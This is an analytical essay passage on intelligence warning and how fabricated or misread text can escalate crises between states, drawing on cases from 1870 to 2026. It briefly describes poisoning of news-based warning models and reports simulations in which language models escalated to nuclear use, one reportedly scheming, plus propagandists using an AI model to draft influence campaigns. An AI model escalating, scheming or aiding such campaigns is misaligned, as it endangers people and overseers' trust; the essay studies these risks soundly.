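France and Germany had much of the same evidence, but Copple says the invasion surprised them because they refused to believe that Vladimir Putin was serious. France's chief of defence staff, General Thierry Burkhard, told Le Monde in March 2022 that French services had thought the cost of conquering Ukraine would be monstrous and that Russia had other options. The services had seen the troops but misjudged Russia's intention. Formal texts such as the draft treaties helped to show that Russia wanted something badly, but they were equally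 compatible with a bluff.

Nobody outside the intelligence services can say how much intercepted text contributed to the warning. American officials released some of their conclusions before the invasion but few of the underlying sources.

The case also shows the danger of requiring every item on a list before giving a warning. Russia ordered no general mobilisation before it invaded on 24 February, so an analyst who waited for one would not have warned of the attack in time.

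### AI forecasting

Software could watch more indicators than any team of analysts, and several governments and companies have tried to build such software. *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025) reviewed these efforts for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, and Britain's Alan Turing Institute. Based on interviews with officials, academics and companies, it concluded that no AI system could reliably predict where a crisis would break out.

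They found three kinds of models. Some give each country a risk score, sometimes two years ahead, but a minister learns nothing new from a score that ranks Niger as less stable than Denmark. Others forecast the outcome of expected events such as elections. The third kind predicts where an event will happen, usually a week or less ahead and in closely watched areas such as the Taiwan Strait.

Models struggle to predict wars mainly because wars are rare. Weather forecasters can learn about cyclones from ordinary storms, but there is no equally rich record for invasions. The people Balakrishnan and colleagues interviewed wanted tens of thousands of conflict events to train on, while most collections held dozens or hundreds. Models also struggle to predict what a single leader will do, since the leader may not have decided yet. Balakrishnan and colleagues therefore saw more promise in tracking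 risk indicators across more data and in working out possible consequences right after a shock. Neither use requires knowing when a war will start.

The company Rhombus Power reportedly used AI to predict the invasion of Ukraine accurately. That prediction is hard to judge without knowing how many false alarms the same system raised about other invasions. In the earlier example, the system with 25 false alarms would catch 80% of attacks, and each success would look impressive on its own.

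One proposed test gives a model only the information that analysts had before Pearl Harbor or the September 11 attacks. This is a fair test of a statistical model trained on earlier data, but a poor test of a language model, which has read hundreds of accounts of what happened next. A better test is to record forecasts now and score them later. At a rate of one attack in 500 weeks, an intelligence service would wait decades for enough attacks to measure how often the model catches them, but it could measure the false-alarm rate within a year or two.

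AI systems have become much better forecasters since those interviews, so some of the study's pessimism about accuracy is probably out of date. There are still few past attacks to learn from, however. Brenner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, expects AI to improve short-term political forecasting but not to end strategic surprise. Brenner's reasons include corrupted data, spoofing by an adversary's AI and leaders who politicise intelligence.

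Corrupted data matters because many warning models use news. Suppose a model counts reports of border incidents and raises an alarm at 50 a week. Quiet weeks average 30 reports, with a standard deviation of 10, so about 2% of them would set off the alarm. If websites start rewording some of the reports and add 10 to the weekly count, 16% of quiet weeks would set it off, even though nothing at the border has changed.

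Retraining the model on the new data can make things worse. It would learn that weeks full of alarming articles usually end peacefully, and would then discount such articles before a real attack. Repeated false alerts had the same effect on British radar operators in 1942, but in a model the effect does not depend on boredom or fatigue.

Balakrishnan and colleagues call the detection of hidden, poisoned or corrupted data a critical technical challenge. They also propose that an analyst compare several models run on different kinds of data, which would help here. If a model that uses news raises an alarm and one that uses satellite data does not, she knows to check the news first. Running a single model twice, once without its text feed, gives part of the same benefit. Grouping rewritten articles before the model counts them deals with the simple case above.

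### Telling a leader that the text is doubtful

An accurate warning can still fail. Ikani (2025) argues in *Beyond the Binary* that warnings should be judged by degree on three separate scales: how good the analysis was, how well it travelled through the organisation and how receptive the leaders were. The Tet Offensive of 1968 shows why a single verdict is unhelpful. Copple cites historians who say American intelligence gave clear warning and leaders did not heed it. However, Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026) write in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* that analysts saw the build-up but did not expect a major offensive during the Tet holiday.

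ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the directive usually called ICD 203, gives American analysts seven ranges of probability for the second scale and the words to use for each.

| Probability | Terms |
|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance, remote |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely, highly improbable |
| 20–45% | Unlikely, improbable |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance, roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | Likely, probable |
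| 80–95% | Very likely, highly probable |
| 95–99% | Almost certain, nearly certain |

Analysts may also state their confidence, which is how much they trust the basis for the judgement. They must not put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two.

The rule has not ended the confusion. A National Intelligence University (2024) paper, finished in 2019, says that ICD 203 never defined the confidence levels and that agencies disagree about what earns each one. Most products seemed to default to "moderate". As an example of a nonsensical pairing, the paper describes analysts who judge with low confidence that an invasion is "almost certainly" coming tomorrow. Specialists also confuse confidence with probability. Copple, in a journal for military officers, describes high, moderate and low confidence as levels of probability.

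The confidence label is especially inadequate when text may not be genuine. Suppose an analyst starts with a 10% chance of attack. Satellite images of ships loading are four times as likely if an attack is coming, which raises the odds from 1:9 to 4:9, or 31%. Several hundred posts describing preparations would, if genuine, be three times as likely if an attack is coming, which would raise the odds to 12:9, or 57%. In ICD 203's terms, an attack is "unlikely" without the posts and "likely" with them.

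If she reports "likely" and adds that she has low confidence, the minister learns that the estimate is shaky but not that it can only fall if the posts turn out to be planted. She does better to give both figures and say what separates them:

"An attack in the next 30 days is unlikely (about 30%). We have moderate confidence in this estimate, which depends on satellite images of ships loading at two ports. An exercise could also explain the loading. Several hundred social media posts describe preparations for an attack. We have given them no weight, because most of the accounts are new and we have not been able to reach any of their owners. If the posts are genuine, an attack is likely (about 57%). Ammunition arriving at the ports would raise our estimate. We expect new images on Thursday."

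American rules support each part. Under ICD 203, analysts should explain how a judgement depends on their assumptions and name the indicators that would change it. The doubts about the posts belong in the overall statement on sources that ODNI encourages. The reason for doubting the posts is the most important part, because "low confidence" alone could equally mean that they are old, second-hand or badly translated.

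ICD 203 also requires daily crisis reports to say when a judgement has changed. If the service later traces the posts to one operator, the analyst can report that the 57% no longer applies and the 30% stands. Had she sent a single blended figure of 45%, she would have to tell the minister that the risk had dropped by a third, although nothing had happened at the ports.

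## How misjudged text can worsen a crisis between states

If planted posts lead a minister to believe that an attack is possible within 30 days and he sends his fleet to sea, the neighbouring state may think the fleet is coming to attack and react accordingly. Misleading text helped to inflame crises long before language models existed. AI fakes circulated in the conflicts of 2025 and 2026, and a few officials repeated fakes, but there is no public evidence that one changed a decision to use force.

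### Routes from text to escalation

*Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (McClafferty, 2026) uses a RAND definition in which a conflict escalates when its intensity or scope crosses a line that at least one side considers important. A state can cross that line on purpose, by accident, or inadvertently, when it acts deliberately but doesn't foresee how the other side will interpret the act. When misjudged text leads to escalation, it is mostly inadvertent, and several things have to go wrong first.

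| Route | What has to go wrong, in order |
|---|---|
| Acting on a false report | A false text reaches someone with authority. He believes it. It changes what he would otherwise have done. He acts before a correction reaches him. The other state answers with force or a threat. |
| Ignoring a true report | Officials take a genuine text for a fake. No other evidence changes their minds. They fail to take a step that would have prevented harm. |
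| Blaming the wrong state | Analysts name the wrong culprit. Their government accuses or punishes it. The accused state retaliates. |
| Public anger | A text reaches many people and turns them against another state. Leaders come to fear the political cost of restraint more than the cost of fighting. The other side's leaders can't back down either. |
| Less time to check | Events, or a fast-spreading story, press leaders to respond. They shorten or skip checks. An error gets through that a longer check would have caught. |

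A false report must pass through several steps to worsen a crisis, and it will usually fail at one of them. Suppose, for illustration, that it has a 10% chance of reaching a minister's briefing. If it does, it has a 20% chance of convincing the minister, then a 30% chance of changing the minister's decision, a 30% chance of prompting action before a correction arrives, and a 20% chance of provoking a forceful response from the other state. The chance that all five happen is 0.036%, or about 1 in 2,800. With a hundred such reports, the chance that at least one passes every step would be about 3.5% if their outcomes were independent, but the same staff would check them all and would probably grow suspicious after the first few.

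Haste is dangerous because it weakens several safeguards at once. If it doubles both the minister's chance of believing the report and his chance of acting before a correction, the overall probability quadruples to about 1 in 700 without any improvement in the fake. Goswami warns that the first report a leader receives can anchor his later judgement, even after accurate intelligence arrives.

In a crisis, officials may ignore a genuine reassurance, such as a denial, an apology or an offer of talks. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of Sudan, describes how general scepticism about deepfakes leads people to reject genuine material. The study concerns the public, and a government that can contact the other side directly should be better at judging whether a message is genuine. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) proposes that disinformation from proxy wars gradually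 weakens the trust that great powers need to reassure each other. This is a hypothesis, because the findings behind it come from conflicts within states.

The damage from a wrong accusation is hard to repair because officials in the accused state know it is innocent. They may decide that the accuser made a mistake or wanted an excuse to attack. Under threat, they have reason to prepare for an attack.

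### The Ems telegram, 1870

In July 1870 France and Prussia were quarrelling over whether a relative of the Prussian king could take the vacant Spanish throne. The relative withdrew, but the French ambassador, Count Benedetti, asked King Wilhelm at the spa town of Ems to promise never to support such a candidacy again. The king refused. An official, Heinrich Abeken, telegraphed an account to the chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, and left him to decide whether to publish the news.

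*Original and Edited Versions of the Ems Dispatch (July 13, 1870)*, from German History in Documents and Images, reproduces both Abeken's telegram and Bismarck's press release. In the telegram, the king tells Benedetti, the French ambassador, that he is waiting for news from the prince's family. When the news comes, he sends an aide to say that it confirms what Benedetti already knew and that he has nothing further to say. The press release leaves out the wait and the confirmation, and goes straight from the French demand to the king's refusal to see the ambassador again.

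Bismarck shortened Abeken's telegram but invented almost nothing. He wrote that the shorter text had a different effect because its form made the announcement seem decisive, not because it used stronger words. Checking each fact would therefore have missed the manipulation. A language model asked to shorten the telegram could cut the same clauses even if no one wanted a war.

Translation made it worse. The French news agency Havas kept the German word *Adjutant*, which meant a high-ranking aide but resembled the French word for a non-commissioned officer. To French readers the next day, it appeared that the king had sent a sergeant to dismiss their ambassador. Crowds in Paris demanded war, and France declared it on 19 July.

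Historians dispute whether public anger narrowed French leaders' choices. Some argue that Napoleon III had already decided to fight, to strengthen his regime, and that France went to war because it expected to win. The French government also had an easy way to check the story, since Benedetti had been at Ems and was sending his own reports to Paris, but those reports made no difference.

### A nuclear threat in reply to a fake story, 2016

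In December 2016 a website called AWD News published an article in which Israel's defence minister appeared to threaten a nuclear attack if Pakistan sent troops to Syria. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, answered on Twitter that "Israel forgets Pakistan is a Nuclear state too". Israel's defence ministry replied on Twitter that the reports were entirely false. According to Dawn's *Khawaja Asif reacts to fake news, Israeli defence ministry clarifies position* (2016), the AWD News headline attributed the threat to the current minister, but the first paragraph attributed it to a former one, Moshe Ya'alon.

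Asif, a senior official, believed the false report and responded to it in public. He only tweeted and gave no military order, Israel replied with a denial rather than a threat, and the exchange escalated no further. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, uses the case to show that national decision-makers can fall for fabricated stories too. Asif could have spotted a contradiction by reading one paragraph past the headline. A forger with a language model could remove that contradiction, but the story's absence from other outlets would still be a reason to doubt it.

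A hoax during an earlier crisis had more serious effects. After the Mumbai attacks of November 2008, a caller posing as India's foreign minister threatened Pakistan's president with war. Pakistani newspapers reported that the air force then went on high alert. This hoax was a phone call rather than a text, but it shows that a false message can provoke more than a tweet when it reaches a president during a real crisis.

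### The planted Qatari statements, 2017

Early on 24 May 2017, the website of Qatar's state news agency quoted the emir, Sheikh Tamim bin Hamad al-Thani, as calling Iran an "Islamic power" and praising Hamas. Qatar said within 45 minutes that hackers had planted the quotations. Saudi government outlets kept broadcasting them, and Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Egypt banned Qatari media. In early June the four countries broke off relations with Qatar and imposed a boycott.

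The accusations over who carried out the hack changed between June and July. On 7 June, Ünver reports, the FBI blamed Russian hackers, and Russia denied it. In July, American intelligence officials told The Washington Post that senior UAE officials had discussed the plan the day before the hack, according to The Independent's reprint of the story, *UAE hacked Qatari government sites, sparking regional upheaval*. The American officials did not know whether the UAE had carried out the hack itself or paid someone else to do it, so both accusations could be partly right. The UAE's foreign affairs minister called the report untrue (DW, *UAE denies Qatar media hack*, 2017).

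If the American officials were right, the UAE's leaders had arranged for the text to appear, so they didn't misjudge it. They needed a pretext, and the statements only had to persuade other people. It is still unclear whether the Saudi, Bahraini and Egyptian leaders believed the quotations, and the American officials could not say whether those governments had taken part.

Qatar's Government Communications Office, in its *Statement by GCO Director in response to NBC News*, claims that the fake quotations also supplied material for the 13 demands the four states made on 23 June. Qatar is an interested party, and the feud was older than the hack. In 2013 the same neighbours had accused it of sheltering their dissidents and supporting the Muslim Brotherhood.

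Ünver (2017), in *Can Fake News Lead to War?*, thinks the intention to escalate already existed and that the planted statements may or may not have affected the decision. He cites an estimate by Marc Owen Jones that 20% of the accounts posting anti-Qatar hashtags were bots, and that preparations had begun in mid-April. *Propaganda, Fake News, and Fake Trends* (Jones, 2019), a later peer-reviewed study, concluded that the bots mainly spread the blockading countries' hostile material about Qatar. Ünver also argues that authoritarian states are more vulnerable to such fakes because they discourage the journalists and civic groups who might expose them.

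Qatar's correction was true, but important readers ignored it. A faster denial would hardly have helped, since the boycott began nearly two weeks after the correction.

### India and Pakistan, May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which called the attack a false flag. India launched strikes on 7 May, and four days of missile, drone and artillery fire followed. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) says the crisis produced unprecedented levels of false information, which still obscures what happened.

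Neog's *A Live-Streamed Crisis* describes fake videos in which India's prime minister and foreign minister seemed to apologise to Pakistan, and a fake audio clip in which Pakistan's prime minister seemed to admit defeat. In another video, a Pakistani general appeared to concede the loss of two aircraft. Thousands of Indian accounts shared it and it reached mainstream news debates before anyone debunked it, according to RNZ (2025). The Center for the Study of Organized Hate (2025), a Washington think tank, analysed 437 misleading posts on X and found that 179 came from verified accounts, including those of politicians and retired officers, according to The Economic Times.

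At least one senior official repeated a fake newspaper headline. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Senate that Britain's Daily Telegraph had called his country's air force "the undisputed king of the skies", a claim that Geo News' *Fact-Check* found to be false. The newspaper confirmed that it had never run the headline, and the fake front page may have been AI-made, according to Full Fact's *Fake Telegraph cover praising Pakistan Air Force spreads online*. Dar spoke after the ceasefire, so his mistake could not have affected the fighting, but it could have encouraged Pakistan to overrate its success.

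Fakes also took up the armed forces' time. General Anil Chauhan, India's most senior officer, said countering false narratives had used 15% of operational effort, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Fake Narratives Consumed 15% of Army's Time During Operation Sindoor*. This is his estimate, and he may have had reason to emphasise Pakistani disinformation.

The Center for the Study of Organized Hate concludes that online falsehoods fed the real escalation. But Neog finds no evidence that governments lost control of information, although official checks could not keep up with viral posts. McClafferty interviewed 30 Indian and Pakistani experts and former officials, and found that perceptions drove the escalation more than objective conditions did. But the most important perceptions were about who was behind Pahalgam and how much force each side could use without risking nuclear war, and neither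 depended on an AI fake.

### Israel and Iran, 2025 and 2026

During the 12-day war of June 2025, BBC journalists found that the three most-viewed fake videos had over 100 million views in total. On 23 June Israel bombed Evin prison in Tehran, and its foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, posted a video that seemed to show the prison gate exploding. Researchers later judged the video to be AI-generated. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, linked it to a network of fake accounts that most likely worked for the Israeli government or a contractor. The strike was real, so the video did not mislead Sa'ar about whether it had happened. There is no public evidence that leaders on either side chose a target or changed their plans because of a fake.

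The same is true so far of the war on Iran that began in February 2026. AI-assisted text circulated, including articles that Iran-based operators placed under invented journalists' names. DiResta (2026) reports in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that Iranian state propagandists used Claude to draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns. But the best-documented effects of open sources on the fighting involve genuine data. According to Goswami, Iran used commercial location data to find and strike American forces, and China gave Iran commercial satellite images in real time.

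The Soufan Center's *War on Minds* (2026) recounts that in December 2025 an African head of state believed an AI-generated video of a military coup in France and sent it to President Macron. Contacting Macron was also the quickest way to find out that the video was false. If he had acted on it first, for instance by recognising the supposed new government, the mistake would have been harder to undo.

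### Experiments and war games

Researchers use games and surveys to study how leaders respond to doubtful evidence in a crisis. In the International Crisis War Game, which *Wargames as Data* (2023) describes, players with nuclear and cyber expertise formed the national security cabinet of an invented country. They spent three hours responding to a crisis in which the organisers varied how vulnerable nuclear command systems were to hacking. In total, 580 people took part in the series of games. Uncertainty about whether an enemy had compromised their own systems did not push teams towards using nuclear weapons first. Overconfidence in their ability to hack the enemy was more dangerous, because it encouraged attacks on its nuclear forces.

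By analogy, leaders may hold back if they doubt a text and strike if they feel sure a stolen plan is genuine. The game is only indirect evidence for this, because it varied the state of computer systems rather than the truth of documents, and its players faced no live opponent who could react to their moves.

Uncertain attribution also restrains the public. In a 2023 survey experiment, the political scientists Kathryn Hedgecock and Lauren Sukin described attacks on the United States and varied the damage, the method and how certain officials were about the culprit. Doubt about the culprit, or delay in naming one, reduced support for retaliation more than less damage did. However, the respondents were told how certain officials were, information that people who see only a viral accusation do not have.

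Other games have tested AI as a decision-maker. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), 214 national security experts played advisers to the American president after a clash with China at sea, and language models played the same two-move game. The players chose a response and set rules for a new AI-enabled weapon. The models' choices were broadly similar to the experts', but they differed significantly on individual actions and could be more aggressive, depending on how the researchers set up the scenario.

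*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) simulated two weeks of dealings among eight invented countries, each run by a language model. All five models it tested escalated at times, in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are now several generations old. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) had newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google play rival leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and no model ever gave way completely. Claude managed escalation much as a sophisticated human might, while GPT was too optimistic and Gemini schemed.

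These results describe what models do when they act as the leader. A government is more likely to use a model as an adviser, and people may then decide more slowly. In a simulated Taiwan crisis that the Carnegie Endowment ran in 2024, leaders delayed decisions while they examined the reasoning behind the AI's recommendations. That delay would protect them from a bad recommendation but could also leave them less time to respond to a real attack.

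None of these games included a forged document among the players' papers, so they did not measure the risk most relevant to machine-generated text. Organisers could measure it cheaply by giving half the teams a fabricated intercept, telling some of those teams that it might be fake, and comparing what all the teams did.

### Scenarios that a machine invents

An intelligence service's own AI tools could also distort a leader's sense of risk. Analysts already use language models to generate scenarios meant to prepare officials for surprises. Some scholars of nuclear strategy worry that officials will treat vivid, detailed scenarios as forecasts.

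If a model keeps producing stories in which China answers American naval activity near Taiwan with a nuclear strike, a planner who reads 40 of them may come to think of that outcome as normal, and his government may raise its alert level. If China responds by raising its own, that will seem to confirm the scenario. A model may also classify an ambiguous act as plainly hostile. When Iran struck an American base in Qatar in June 2025, it took care to avoid casualties. Human analysts recognised this as restraint, but a system that counted missiles might have recorded only an attack.

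The 40 stories are very weak evidence about the true risk. If the model would write 40 nuclear endings out of 50 whether that risk were 1% or 5%, the stories have a likelihood ratio of 1. The endings are also likely to be too violent, because people write much more about wars than about crises that ended without war, and models learn from what people have written.

The argument is plausible, but it depends on hypothetical cases and simulations like the ones above. There is no public case of a government raising its alert because of a generated scenario. AI can also calm a crisis. Analytic tools reportedly helped clarify activity at Pakistani military bases during a recent crisis with India, which made it less likely that someone would mistake routine movements for nuclear preparations. The scholars Holmes and Wheeler argue that a detached machine analysis could help leaders see a confrontation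 from the other side's point of view.

### The case that fakes rarely matter

Leaders seldom depend on open text alone. In 1870 France had an ambassador on the spot, and in 2025 India and Pakistan had radar, satellites and their own pilots. A fake that contradicts such sources will usually fail, though perhaps not within the first hour.

Many fakes also reach few people, as the Iranian "Bogus Bylines" comments did. DiResta writes that AI can improve the quality and quantity of influence campaigns, but does not settle whether they change opinion. ISD's *Missiles and misinformation* (2025) found that false claims about the India–Pakistan fighting reached millions on X. But people who saw the claims did not necessarily believe them, and much of the audience already supported one side.

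Doubt can also make people careful. Neog noticed that Indian security experts she respected were unusually quiet during the fighting, and she relied on official briefings for fear of spreading false news. Television channels, however, broadcast video-game footage and AI-generated scenes that they later had to retract.

The historical cases mostly support the sceptics. In 1870 and 2017, the governments that escalated probably wanted a confrontation, and the text gave them an occasion for one. In 2016 the minister was fooled, but the exchange ended with a denial. Misjudged text is most likely to matter when leaders are undecided, frightened and short of time, as Pakistan's were during the 2008 hoax call.

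The lack of known cases from 2025 and 2026 is weaker evidence than it seems, because leaders have little reason to admit that a fake fooled them. Bismarck's edited version of the Ems telegram helped to start a war in 1870, and his successor published the original in 1892.

### Remedies between states

| Remedy | What it can correct | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline | A false report or a misread move | Staff and equipment in peacetime, and an awkward call in wartime |
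| Agreed checking period | Haste | Lost time if the threat is real |
| Sharing evidence | A wrong accusation | Exposed sources |
| Public exposure | Public belief in a fake | Staff time, and more publicity for the fake |

Hotlines have the best record. During the Cuban missile crisis, a message from the Soviet leader took about half a day to reach Washington in readable form. The two governments set up a direct link in 1963 and chose written messages over voice, partly to avoid mistakes in translation. During the 1967 Middle East war, President Johnson used the link to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying only to help a damaged ship, the USS *Liberty*. In May 2025, senior officers of India and Pakistan agreed to a ceasefire over their own hotline, after diplomacy that included the United States.

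With a secure line, each side also knows where a message came from, though not whether it is true. The line works only if someone answers. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The 2008 hoax shows why the line needs a way to verify the caller. Voice cloning would make an ordinary telephone even less safe today.

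**Agreed checking periods** would commit governments to wait a few hours before responding to an unverified text. No pair of rivals seems to have adopted such a period. The nearest precedent is the Vienna Document, a set of European military agreements under which a state must answer questions about unusual military activity within 48 hours. Ukraine used it in February 2022 to ask Russia about its troops, and Russia did not give the required explanation.

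Waiting can be worthwhile even if the other side doesn't cooperate. Suppose, for illustration, that acting on a false alarm does 10 units of harm, that a six-hour check catches half of false alarms, and that a six-hour delay adds 20 units of harm if the attack is real. Waiting then prevents 5 units of harm on average when the alarm is false and adds 20 when it is real, so it is the better choice if the chance of a real attack is below 20%. But if rivals announced the waiting period publicly, an attacker could plan to strike during it. A private rule that covers text but not radar warnings would avoid most of that risk.

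**Sharing evidence** lets the accused state check it. After the Mumbai attacks, India gave Pakistan a dossier that included transcripts of intercepted calls between the gunmen and their handlers. Within weeks, Pakistan acknowledged that some of the planning had taken place on its soil. After the Pahalgam attack, Pakistan offered to join a neutral investigation, but India did not accept.

Language models weaken this remedy when the evidence is text, because the accused state can say that a machine wrote the transcript. Details that it can verify for itself, such as phone numbers and bank transfers, are more persuasive, but they also reveal more about how the accuser got them. Goswami notes that sharing open-source material avoids this problem because it exposes no agents, but warns that a state that shares falsified open-source material can damage its reputation and its partners' trust.

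Governments can quickly expose a false story in public, and they often do. Israel's denial in 2016 worked because Pakistan had nothing to gain from the story. Qatar's denial failed because Saudi and Emirati outlets ignored it. On X in May 2025, only 73 of the 437 misleading posts carried a Community Note, the platform's crowd-written correction. South Asian Voices, a policy magazine, recommends that India and Pakistan reform their media, regulate AI and widen international cooperation on factual information during crises. Such cooperation would let a neutral body issue a correction that neither side could dismiss as enemy propaganda. Provenance labels such as the C2PA standard could help that body check images and video, and *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* suggests they would make disinformation more difficult. Anyone can retype a quotation, however, so the body would still have to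 ask the person who supposedly said it.
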